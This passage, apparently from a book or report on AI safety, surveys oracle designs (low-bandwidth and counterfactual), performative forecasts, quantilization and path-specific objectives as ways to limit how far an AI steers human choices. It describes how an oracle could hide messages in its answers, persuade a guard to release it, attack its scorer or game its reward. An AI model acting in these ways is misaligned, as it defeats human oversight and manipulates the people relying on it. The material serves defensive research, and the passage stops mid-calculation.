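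A direct test could give every participant access to the same options, with fixed and accurate descriptions. Researchers would pick a target option at random for each participant. One group would see lists sorted by a fixed score, and another would see lists from a model trained to get targets chosen. The difference in how often the two groups chose the target would measure how much the model's training let it steer choices, provided that no participant had been involved in that training. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would show whether steering grows with ability. A third group would see lists that the model couldn't adapt to the individual, which would show how much personalising adds.

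Such a test would need more people than the book experiment, which had about 400 per group so that it could detect differences of around ten points. Detecting a five-point difference takes roughly four times as many people, or 1,600 per group. The test would also need choices that people care about more than an e-book they would swap for a dollar.

Until someone runs that experiment, the 6.8-point gain from putting a book first is the nearest available figure, but it isn't an upper limit. It came from a rule that promoted a randomly picked book and did not control which other books appeared beside it. A trained model could choose both the book to promote and the books shown with it.

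## Oracle designs that restrict what may be output

A designer who can't measure how much a system would steer its readers can still limit what it can output. Oracle researchers took this approach well before today's language models existed, because they had in mind a machine much cleverer than the people questioning it. *Thinking inside the box* found that even an AI limited to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

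Armstrong explained the main difficulty in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). People act on answers, so even a physically isolated machine can affect the world as long as someone reads its output. It could offer a brilliant invention with a hidden fault, tailor its arguments to each reader, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. The paper cites five games in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text channel and another person played its guard. Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to release him in three of them. Five games between people are too little evidence to estimate the odds, but they show that text alone can be enough to persuade a guard.

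Armstrong suggested limiting the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down this kind of attack. A probability with three significant figures leaves more room for hidden messages, but users would need fewer follow-up questions. He added that an oracle can still influence people through the content of short answers.

He also argued that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. Groups with opposite values would want very different agents, but they would all want an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument is more convincing for a forecast of the river's level than for a ranking of flood plans, because the groups would disagree about the weights.

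In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to remove an oracle's motive or means to manipulate. A low-bandwidth oracle may only pick its answer from a short list of permitted answers. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the rare episodes in which nobody reads its answer. *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, compares the task to a cryptography problem in which Alice wants an answer from her oracle but must keep the oracle from passing key information to an eavesdropper.

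Both designs need episodic reward, which depends on only one question and is settled before anyone asks the next. Without it, an oracle might give a poor answer now because that answer leads to easier questions later.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

The users write a list L of permitted answers before they ask the question, and leave off anything that would be dangerous to read. The oracle then returns one item from L, so it can't argue for its own release unless the list contains such an argument.

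Armstrong and O'Rorke use the example of choosing a stock. The users list some stocks, the oracle names one, and its reward depends on how well that stock does compared with the others:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

Here o is the answer, |L| is the number of stocks on the list, and r(o) is the rank of the named stock at the end of the period. With 11 stocks, the oracle earns 1 if its stock comes first, 0.5 if it comes sixth and 0 if it comes last.

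Investors may buy the stock because the oracle named it, which makes this a potentially self-fulfilling answer, one that becomes true, or more nearly true, because people read it and act on it. The design doesn't prevent that. It does give accurate answers under a condition that Armstrong and O'Rorke call "top answer preserving": the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing must still be best when the oracle gives it. If o* is that answer, the condition requires

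E[R(o*) | o* is published] ≥ E[R(o) | o is published] for every o in L,

where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose stocks A, B and C would grow by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a stock adds two percentage points to its growth. If the oracle names A, A grows by 7% and comes first. If it names B, B grows by 6% and also comes first. If it names C, C grows by 3% and still comes last. The condition holds because naming A earns the full reward, but naming B does too, so the oracle has no reason to prefer A. If the reward were equal to the named stock's growth, the oracle would prefer A, because 7% is more than 6%.

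The condition can also fail. If naming A made cautious investors take their profits and cut its growth to 3%, A would fall behind B and earn only 0.5. The oracle would then name B, although A would have been the better stock if the oracle had named neither.

A list of safe answers can become unsafe when users ask more than one question, because the answers can be combined. An oracle that returns one letter at a time, for example, can eventually spell out a dangerous message. Resetting the oracle between questions only partly solves this. Suppose Alice asks one oracle for half of a design and a second oracle for the other half, and can't check the first half until she has both. The first oracle's reward is still undecided when the second answer arrives, so the second answer can affect it. Each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released, and receive more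 reward than an honest answer would have earned.

Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts, so that users can check each answer before asking for the next. Many practical questions don't divide this way. For example, raising the embankment on either side of a river might be safe on its own, while raising both sends the whole flood to the next town, and users who checked each answer separately wouldn't discover this.

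### Counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual oracle can give a long answer, because its protection comes from the rule that decides when it earns anything. An episode runs as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, o, which a machine keeps sealed.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of this erasure event, E, might be one in 100.
3. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next.
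4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. Once the real outcome, F, is known, a machine compares it with o and sets the reward.

In symbols, R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. The expected reward is

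E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The random device fixes P(E), so the oracle can raise its reward only by improving its score in the erased episodes. If S is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)², the expected score in those episodes is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody has read the answer, so it doesn't affect the variance of F. The oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer, which makes the squared bracket zero.

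If the oracle is scored on answers that people do read, both F and its variance in the same formula may depend on o, so the oracle can improve its score by giving an answer that makes the world easier to predict.

This works only under two conditions. First, a machine must be able to score the answer without human help, since a human judge who read it would bring back the influence that the erasure removed. Automatic scoring is easy for a forecast of next week's river level but not for an essay on flood policy. Second, users must not ask again after an erasure, though they will be tempted to because they wanted the answer. If they read a second answer before the river peaks, it can change the outcome used to score the first.

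A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers will be erased as well. Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on a bizarre world. If the chance of one erasure is ε, the chance of n in a row is εⁿ, and Alice would probably be acting strangely by the end of such a run. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeats.

Another reader pointed out that an oracle could put the same dangerous message in every answer until Alice read it. Armstrong answered that an oracle with episodic reward gains nothing from this, because the episode ends before she reads the message. The reader objected that this assumes the oracle will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers define the reward, so they can make it episodic and train the oracle on it. This doesn't establish what the oracle will learn from that training.

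### Forecasts that change company profits

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the difference with a simulation of 26 companies whose profits depend partly on what an oracle predicts for them. Take a company with a base profit of 6, which is what it earns if nobody publishes a prediction. If someone publishes the prediction p, the company earns

4.2 + 0.6p.

A published prediction of 6 therefore produces a profit of 7.8. If the predictor learns from this and publishes 7.8 next time, the profit rises to 8.88. Publishing 8.88 gives about 9.53. The gap between prediction and profit shrinks by 40% with each step, and both converge to 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

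A counterfactual oracle learns only from the unpublished episodes, so it predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 7.8, so the oracle is wrong by 1.8. The predictor scored on published answers is exactly right, but the company earns 75% more than it would have without a prediction.

The error can put options in the wrong order. Suppose a second company earns 7 whatever anyone predicts. The counterfactual oracle ranks it above the first company, 7 to 6. Once investors have read the list, the first company earns 7.8 and should have come first. The ranking would have been correct if nobody had read it, and the oracle didn't choose it for its effect, but reading it still led investors to raise the first company's profit by 30%.

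The simulation is an illustration that uses a simple rule with one stable answer. Other rules can make a predictor dishonest as well as influential. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the best-scoring published forecast doesn't come true, even when exactly one forecast would come true if published.

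For example, suppose a builder has a 20% chance of going bankrupt if the published forecast is 0%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by four points because banks become nervous. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is one-third. The predictor's penalty is the squared error.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of bankruptcy | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
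| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.208 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.222 |

The predictor gets its best score by publishing 0%, which is false by its own estimate. This forecast makes the builder more likely to stay solvent, and a nearly certain outcome can be predicted with little error. The squared error rewards reassuring the banks only because doing so makes the outcome more certain, though it may also be good for everyone. If a high forecast made bankruptcy more certain, the predictor could improve its score by publishing one and ruining the builder.

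*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found the same incentive in a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructed a simple class of scoring rules that avoids it there. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor is scored only on its lead over the other, neither gains from a change that makes the outcome equally easy for both to predict.

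### What the two designs leave open to steering

Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted to stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. Influencing which flood plan a town council chooses is much less serious, but an oracle can do it with answers that look harmless. The table shows how their designs apply to the parts of a display.

| Part of the display | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
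|---|---|---|
| Which options appear | Users decide when they write the list | The oracle decides, unless users fix the options |
| Wording | Users decide | The oracle decides, unless it may answer only with names or numbers |
| Order | The oracle picks one option out | The oracle, or a rule that sorts its answers |
| Effect on readers | Can raise the reward | Can't raise the reward |

If the council writes the list, a low-bandwidth oracle can't leave out the pumping station or describe only the embankment's faults. But naming one plan is a recommendation, which goes further than a ranking, and councils that trust the oracle may follow it. In the persuasion models, two possible messages can give as much influence as any larger number.

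Which plan the oracle names then depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose it must name one of two plans, and its reward is the rating residents give the finished work a year later. Plan X would be rated 60 if the oracle didn't name it and 65 if it did. Plan Y would be rated 50 unnamed and 75 named, because residents are unsure about it and would trust the oracle's choice. The oracle names Y because 75 is higher than 65. The council may be glad of the choice if the endorsement attracts better engineers to Y, but if it changes only the ratings residents give, the town gets the worse plan with a high rating.

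Using the design to produce a whole ranking weakens it further. To rank ten plans, the council could ask for the best one, strike it off and repeat, which takes nine questions. Those nine answers let the oracle choose any of the 3.6 million possible orders. Each reward must also be settled before the next question is asked, so if judging a plan takes a year, the ranking takes nine years.

A counterfactual oracle is better protected against optimised steering. It is rewarded only for episodes in which no council reads the screen, so no council's choice or rating can affect its reward. The outcome-driven system hid plan B to make plan A more popular, but a counterfactual oracle would get no reward for doing so.

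But the reward does not depend on any part of the answer that the scoring machine ignores. If the machine checks only the predicted damage for each plan, the oracle earns the same reward whatever sentences it puts around those numbers. The design gives it no reason either to make those sentences manipulative or to avoid doing so. A careful designer would let the oracle print only what the machine scores, and would leave the wording and order to a fixed template like those in proposals for display rules.

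The remaining influence is accidental. The council will still pay more attention to the plan at the top, and reading a forecast can lead people to change the outcome. Suppose the AI predicts that 90 houses would stay dry if nobody read the prediction. Residents who read it could cancel their own precautions, and fewer houses would then stay dry.

### The search for useful questions

Armstrong acknowledged that these safety restrictions make an oracle less useful. Users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long conversation to clarify what they mean, and a counterfactual answer describes a world they don't live in. His post *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions, to find out how much useful work the restricted oracles could still do.

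His example was a donor choosing among a million research projects. The donor can't ask which project is best, because no machine can score the answer. He suggested that the donor ask the low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, fund that team and another picked at random, and reward the oracle if the donor judges a year later that the named team did better. With the counterfactual oracle, the donor commits to funding two random teams whenever an answer is erased and comparing them after a year. The oracle names the team it predicts would beat the others most consistently.

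The commitment makes the question answerable, but it loses value when the choice matters. The five flood plans described earlier have an average value of 6 to the council, and the best is worth 9. If an erasure obliges the council to build a plan at random, the council loses 3 on average each time. At one erasure in 100 questions, the average loss is only 0.03 per question, but a town whose answer is erased may get dredging instead of an embankment. Training is also slow, because an oracle that learns only from erased episodes needs about 10,000 questions to collect 100 useful results.

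*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced that Wei Dai had won the prize for the counterfactual design with entries that used the oracle to speed up difficult human work. One asked the oracle to predict the best posts that a forum for AI safety researchers would publish during a future period if nobody saw its answer. A program would score the prediction by its similarity to the real posts. Readers would get ideas sooner that people would have had anyway. Dai noted that if the similarity program were insecure, the oracle might produce text that attacked the program instead of matching the posts.

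Dai and an entrant called William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth design, Dai for using an oracle to predict crime and William_S for using one to criticise plans. Criticism suits a short list well because a council can check whether "the pumps need mains power" is a real problem. But an oracle that may raise one objection to one plan can also steer the council by choosing which plan to criticise, much as the book-selling models did when they attached warnings to rival titles.

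A pseudonymous entrant, cousin_it, won $150 for finding a flaw in one way of using a counterfactual oracle. People promise that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will spend a week writing the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle predicts that message. But during that week they may consult another oracle about the week after, and so on, forming a chain. If a hostile AI appears anywhere in the chain, it can write the message that everyone earlier receives. Participants in the discussion found a partial remedy, which is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer from an oracle with a range of N days is erased.

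This flaw can arise even when the AI has no motive to steer, because its prediction can reflect the influence of people who do. Suppose the oracle predicts which flood plan the council would choose after a month of debate without the oracle's help. During that month, builders would advertise, lobby and brief the newspapers. The prediction would include the effect of that campaign, but the council would see the prediction before any of the campaign had happened and might take it for impartial advice.

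One entry combined the two designs. The oracle picks an answer from a short list. If there is an erasure, the users pick an answer from the same list at random, carry it out and measure the result. The oracle earns that result if its own pick happens to match, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward for answering o is

P(E) × (1/|L|) × E[result | users carry out o without knowing the oracle's pick].

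The first two factors are the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by naming the option that would work best without its endorsement. In the earlier example it would name plan X, which scores 60 unaided, instead of plan Y. This removes the self-fulfilling advantage that the low-bandwidth design leaves in place. However, it makes rewards rare, since with ten answers and one erasure in 100, the oracle can be rewarded on only one question in 1,000.

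The entry also proposed running many such oracles in sequence to build up a long answer, and stopping at the first erasure. With 20 oracles and the same chance of erasure for each, the users would get all 20 parts about 82% of the time. Parts that are safe separately could still be unsafe together.

### Whether training produces the intended oracle

Even if a reward makes a counterfactual answer the best one, a trained system may not give that answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, list several kinds of predictor that would do equally well on historical data, where no forecast affected the outcome. After training, one might predict the world as it will be once people have read the forecast, while another might predict the world as it would be if they hadn't.

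They call the safest kind of oracle consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores any connection between its forecast and the world. A counterfactual oracle may not be consequence-blind, because it could answer a question about a world in which nobody reads its answer while choosing that answer for its effect on actual readers. Similarly, a person asked "Who would win, Harry Potter or Superman?" is talking about an imaginary world but may choose an answer to impress friends in the real one.

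Suppose a predictor does account for its effect, and two forecasts would each be accurate if published. One gives outcome A an 80% chance and the other gives it 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score chooses the 80% forecast, because the outcome is then less uncertain. A predictor that reports what it believes has no such preference. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Both predictors have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to do further calculations that do not improve its score in training.

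They are less sure about episodic reward. Training may well produce an oracle that cares about one question at a time, but no known method guarantees this or tests for it. An oracle that cared about its total accuracy might prefer a world where people ask it many easy questions in quick succession. A commenter thought such oracles would be short-sighted by default and wondered why anyone would do anything else. Another replied that ordinary methods, such as training on human feedback, can easily introduce longer-term aims.

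Several counterfactual oracles can also undo each other's protection, even when each follows its rule. Suppose two investment firms each have one, and both oracles predict the profits of the company with a base profit of 6. Each predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast but investors will read the other's. If one oracle publishes q, the correct forecast for the other is 4.2 + 0.6q. Both forecasts can be correct in this sense only if both are 10.5, which is where a predictor with no protection would have settled.

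Telling the oracle to imagine a world in which it doesn't exist fails for a similar reason, since people there would probably build another one. The oracle could imagine a world in which no oracle is possible, but that world might differ from ours too much to be informative, and nobody can produce training data from it. A commenter proposed imagining instead that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions. That world is closer to ours and gives people no reason to build a replacement. Training data would still be a problem, because experimenters can erase one oracle's answer but not every oracle's.

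Another worry about the designs in *Oracle paper* is that a very capable oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about what similar oracles have already done elsewhere. It would reason that if it gives a dangerous answer, others like it probably did too, and one of them may already be on the way to release it. This requires an oracle that reasons in an unusual way and expects many copies of itself to exist. The worry matters much less for a machine that sorts flood plans than for the superintelligence the designers had in mind.

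### Forecasts that allow for their readers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a more recent paper on Scientist AI, suggests asking the counterfactual question without actually erasing any outputs. The AI would estimate the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. If this assumption contradicts what the system has learned about the world, the question has no definite answer and any probability could seem valid. Nor can the predictions be tested, as they can in the original design, against episodes in which the output really was erased.

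By 2026 Bengio and colleagues had moved to forecasts that account for the effects of publication. Their Predictor treats the published answer as an outside intervention and estimates what would follow from each possible answer. For the company with a base profit of 6, it would estimate that publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and that publishing 10.5 leads to 10.5. The scaffold around it then looks for a forecast that would come true if published. If several would, it picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none would, it can pick the forecast that comes closest.

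This scaffold would publish 10.5, the same number as the predictor that learns from published answers. Anyone can inspect how it reached that number, and the Predictor isn't rewarded for the effect. But choosing among several true forecasts by their consequences is still optimised steering, even if the criterion is good and everyone can read it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends the training method as one layer of protection and argues for pairing it with independent verification and operational controls.

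Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers for a simpler reason. Someone who asks a question intends to read the reply, so the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and the answer describes the wrong situation. He thinks the danger is in letting the oracle choose among several answers that would each come true if given, not in influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

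In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. If the forecast is 10%, they stay away and the chance becomes 10%. If it is 90%, the startup attracts money and effort, and the chance becomes 90%. A forecast of 80% would also come true, but only precariously. Her question allows any of these answers, so the oracle's choice among them helps determine the startup's future.

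Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any subset of it and acted on that subset, including the empty set, which represents the oracle giving no information. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which Heitzig proves always exists. If the forecast can't affect the outcome, the set contains only one number.

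The rule is easy to use when the answer has to be an interval and readers react in a fairly regular way. The interval runs from what would happen with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company in the simulation, that is a profit of 6 to 10.5. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer and the upper end is the forecast that comes true when published, so the reader sees how much of the profit depends on the forecast.

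The startup example shows where the rule becomes awkward. Heitzig assumes a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing. The smallest set then covers the range from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic forecasts. A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling forecasts alike gives the range from 10% to 90%. The founder would probably give up after reading the smaller set and would learn very little from the larger one. Heitzig calls the choice between them a real modelling decision. The designer now makes that decision instead of the oracle, and it could determine whether the company gets built.

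## Display rules and tests that limit steering

A designer can let a system show a full list, rather than only a name or a number, and set rules for how it selects, describes and orders the plans. Most of these rules are cheap and need no new AI research. But few researchers have tested them on ranked lists, so much of the evidence comes from forms, donations and simulated games.

### Rules for selecting options

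The strictest rule takes selection away from the system. The council could write the list itself, as users of a low-bandwidth oracle do, or get it from a body with no stake in the result, such as a river authority. The system then can't leave the pumping station off the list, although it can still give that option a low score. But the council loses much of the benefit of the system, which can search 1,000 plans when an engineer might think of eight. Whoever supplies the list also gains the power of an agenda setter.

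A milder version lets the system propose a list and the council add to it. In the earlier example of five flood plans, a councillor who added the embankment to a list showing only the storage basin would raise the council's result from 5 to 9. This works only if a councillor already knows about the missing plan.

A designer could also publish an inclusion rule, such as "the ten plans with the lowest cost per house kept dry, and no more than two of any type". An auditor with the same data can run the rule again and check that the screen matches. The rule is the same for every reader, so the system can't tailor the selection to a particular council. The system's owner could still try 50 rules and publish the one that sells the most embankments. Requiring the owner to fix the rule before the plans arrive makes this harder. A fixed rule may also exclude an excellent plan because it narrowly misses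 the cut-off or is the third of its type.

The screen could also give the number of plans left out and show a few of them. The number alone would probably do little, as the fault-tree experiment suggested. A random sample is more useful because it can expose a list that is poor throughout. If one in ten of the 990 missing plans is better than anything on the list, a sample of 20 will include at least one better plan about 88% of the time. But if the system has hidden a single good plan, the sample will include it only 2% of the time. Someone would also have to read the 20 extra plans, though an auditor could do this on behalf of many councils.

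### Rules for describing options

A fixed template gives the same attributes for every plan, in the same units and order. It would stop a system from listing construction risks for every plan except the one it favours. The book-selling models used a similar tactic. In that experiment, sponsored books gained far less when the assistant kept to the catalogue's descriptions, but the persuasive assistant could also recommend books openly, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

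Someone still has to choose the template's attributes, and leaving out reliability would favour the pumping station over the buyout, as in the earlier comparison. A template also leaves out whatever is unusual about a plan, such as an embankment's route through a graveyard. A short remarks field would let the system mention the graveyard, but would also give it back some freedom over wording.

The template can print both the gain and the loss when a figure reads differently each way, as in "90 of 100 houses stay dry and ten flood." The system then can't choose the more persuasive half, although one half still comes first. The main drawback is length. Ten plans with five attributes each make 50 entries, and doubling them gives the council 100. If long lists tire readers and tired readers pick the top plan, a rule meant to weaken framing could strengthen the effect of order.

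### Rules for ordering options

If the system shuffles ten plans for each council, no builder can count on the advantage of being listed first. But each reader still sees one option first, as voters do on California's ballots, where the order of names is rotated.

Shuffling also throws away the information in the ranking. Suppose 30% of councils take whatever comes first, and the other 70% read everything and find the best plan 60% of the time. If the system puts the best plan first 80% of the time, the share of councils that choose it is

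0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 66%.

With a random order, the best plan comes first only 10% of the time, and the share of councils choosing it falls to 45%. If a dishonest system never put the best plan first, that share would be 42%, so shuffling would raise it by only three percentage points. Shuffling might still be worthwhile if the dishonest system puts a terrible plan first, because the share of councils taking that plan without reading further would fall from 30% to 3%.

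A compromise is to shuffle only the plans whose scores are too close to rank reliably. With a weight of 0.6 on protection, the embankment scores 6.6, the pumping station 6.4 and the buyout 5.4. The system could show the first two in random order and keep the buyout third. In the search-ranking experiment on warnings, alternating between the two sides removed the effect of order, but flood plans rarely divide into two sides.

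### Telling readers about the influence

Another approach is to leave the display unchanged and tell people that it may influence them. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. Some participants got a form with the boxes for comfort already ticked, and others got one with the boxes for prolonging life ticked. Some participants learned about the ticks before filling in the form, and others only afterwards.

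Across five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, 46.9% of unwarned participants chose comfort when it was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was the default. Among warned participants, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%. The warning seems to have cut the gap from about 17 points to about 10, though Loewenstein and colleagues say only that it may have weakened the default. When the unwarned participants learned about the defaults and filled in a second form with no boxes ticked in advance, a gap of 11 points remained.

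People who were warned also learned that other participants had the opposite default, so they had little reason to read the ticks as a recommendation, and something else must explain the remaining effect. Firm preferences protected people better than the warning did. On the question about the overall goal of care, about 80% chose comfort whichever default they had. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, who are more educated than most Americans. In an earlier study, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 seriously ill patients, and the default had a large effect even on the overall goal.

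In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would give to a climate fund. Most groups saw a default of €8, with explanations that differed between groups.

| Display | Average gift | Gave exactly the default |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | – |
| Default, no explanation | €3.24 | 20% |
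| Default, with a note that it might influence the decision | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with a note that it was meant to encourage higher gifts | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both notes | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default didn't differ significantly, but each had only 39 to 46 students, which is too few to show that the notes made no difference. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the note about influence could have lowered gifts by as much as about €2.00 or raised them by as much as about €0.50. The default added only €1.57, so the note could have cancelled that increase or had no effect.

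Bruns and colleagues mention two studies, besides the one on advance directives, that found no evidence that disclosure weakens defaults. *Transparent by choice* reports that people complied more with digital defaults when those who set them volunteered the purpose. Perhaps openness makes the person setting the default seem more trustworthy.

Most of this research tests whether nudges still work when governments disclose them, so a persistent effect counts as a success. The same result is a problem for a council that relies on disclosure for protection. A note that the order "might influence your decision" leaves out how far it has moved the reader and in which direction, so the reader can't easily correct for it. Disclosure still has some value because it is easy to provide and lets journalists and rival builders object. Adding a button that shows the same plans in a different order would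 help the council more.

### Sampling a good display instead of the best one

A designer can also change what the system optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed one way of doing this while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. Her method, quantilization, picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. Applied to flood plans, it would work as follows:

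1. Designers choose a base distribution, which gives a probability to every possible display. It might describe the lists that competent engineers would write.
2. The system scores the displays by the reward it expects from each.
3. It picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities from the base distribution.

If D(d) is the base probability of display d, the probability that the system shows it, Q(d), has a limit:

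Q(d) ≤ D(d) / q.

Suppose q is 0.1 and engineers would write a certain harmful list with a probability of 0.0001. The system will show that list with a probability of at most 0.001, however high it scores. A system that always chose the top-scoring list might show it every time. The limit applies to every display, so the expected harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause.

An engineer could approximate this by drawing 100 lists from the base distribution and showing one of the ten highest-scoring lists at random. Best-of-N, a common way of improving language model output, has a similar limit. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so with ten draws, no answer can be more than ten times as likely as it would be with a single draw.

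Two papers on language models suggest why a designer would want such a limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-N goes wrong when the scores are accurate only for typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of answers the scoring model is uncertain about. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that stronger selection can improve true quality up to a threshold and then reduce it. Neither paper is about ranked lists, but a score for lists would have the same weakness if it came from a limited set of past examples.

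Quantilization protects a council much better from rare displays than from common ones. If 2% of the engineers' lists put the most profitable plan first, a system with q = 0.1 could do so up to 20% of the time. If 30% of their lists do, the limit is above 100%, so the system could put that plan first on every screen. Much of the steering described so far uses ordinary-looking lists like these.

Designers must also choose a base distribution, and MIRI says that the method depends strongly on it. If all 10^30 lists were equally likely, nearly every draw would be a haphazard collection of plans. Sampling from the top tenth would typically give a list about as good as the best of 20 drawn at random. Lists from a shopping site's records would be more sensible, but they might reflect years of optimised steering.

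Repeated use weakens the limit. If a council consults the system five times during a project, a particular harmful sequence of five lists can become 100,000 (10^5) times as likely. Total harm stays within ten times the base level if each list causes harm separately, but may exceed that if their effects combine, for instance if the first four lists make the fifth look reasonable.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds however much the score overstates an option's value, but only if there is a limit to how far it can understate it. Without that limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. He also tested the method in three simulated tasks involving a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball machine. The quantilizers beat programs that simply maximised the score, which exploited it and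 did badly at the real task. Compared with a program that copied human players, the quantilizers did clearly better in the hopping task but somewhat worse in the other two. Much of the protection may therefore come from staying close to what people do. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Removing the reward for changing the reader

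Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for certain kinds of influence. Designers draw a diagram of how the system's action affects the world, with arrows leading from the action to the reward. They then mark some parts of the world, such as a person's preferences or political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what those parts should be like and easy to do harm by changing them deliberately.

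The system earns its reward as if the delicate parts had developed the way they would have under some default action. If Z(d) is the state of the delicate parts after display d, and d₀ is the default display, the objective changes from

U(d, Z(d)) to U(d, Z(d₀)).

The paper illustrates this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts while a person blocks the short path. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, and going the long way earns 1. If the person's position is delicate and the calculation keeps it fixed at "on the path", pushing earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

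In the flood-plan example, the delicate part is the weight the council gives to protection. This weight starts at 0.5, and the council prefers the pumping station (6.5) to the embankment (6.0) and the buyout (5.5). The system receives a reward of 1 if the council adopts the embankment. Adding genuine photographs of past floods would raise the weight to 0.6 and put the embankment ahead.

| Display | Council's weight afterwards | Council's choice | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
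|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three plans | 0.5 | Pumping station | 0 | 0 |
| All three plans, with photographs | 0.6 | Embankment | 1 | 0 |
| Pumping station left out | 0.5 | Embankment | 1 | 1 |

The path-specific objective removes the reward for the photographs, because a council with its original weight would still have chosen the pumping station. The designer would also need a selection rule, because the objective still rewards leaving the pumping station out, which changes the choice without changing the council's preferences.

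If the designer treated the council's beliefs as delicate too, the system would no longer be rewarded for misleading the council about the plans. But a display informs people by changing their beliefs, so the system would also lose its reward for explaining the plans well. If the designer marks as delicate everything the display changes in the council members' minds, all displays with the same plans earn the same reward. A fixed rule then has to decide wording and order, much as it does for a system that only reports scores.

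Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click come back more often. An ordinary system gradually made predictable users' tastes even more predictable. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

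Some of the change remained, because even random recommendations shifted the users' interests. The method removes the incentive to influence people but not the influence itself. On a ranked list, for instance, the top plan would still benefit from its position. The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be bad, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

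The method also needs a default display, which brings back the problem that no list is neutral. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone can't isolate those that work by changing preferences, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also measure beliefs and preferences and decide on ethical grounds which of them the system may try to change.

### Testing a display for steering

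The measure of steering defined earlier is the difference in choice shares between two displays of the same plans and facts. It works regardless of the rules or objective that produced a display. To apply it, researchers randomly assign participants to see either the display under test or a second one, such as one that sorts the plans by a published score and describes them with a template. If the test concerns plans missing from the first screen, participants in both groups should be able to find those plans with a search box.

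The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the shift. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If the shares under the two displays are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the formula gives

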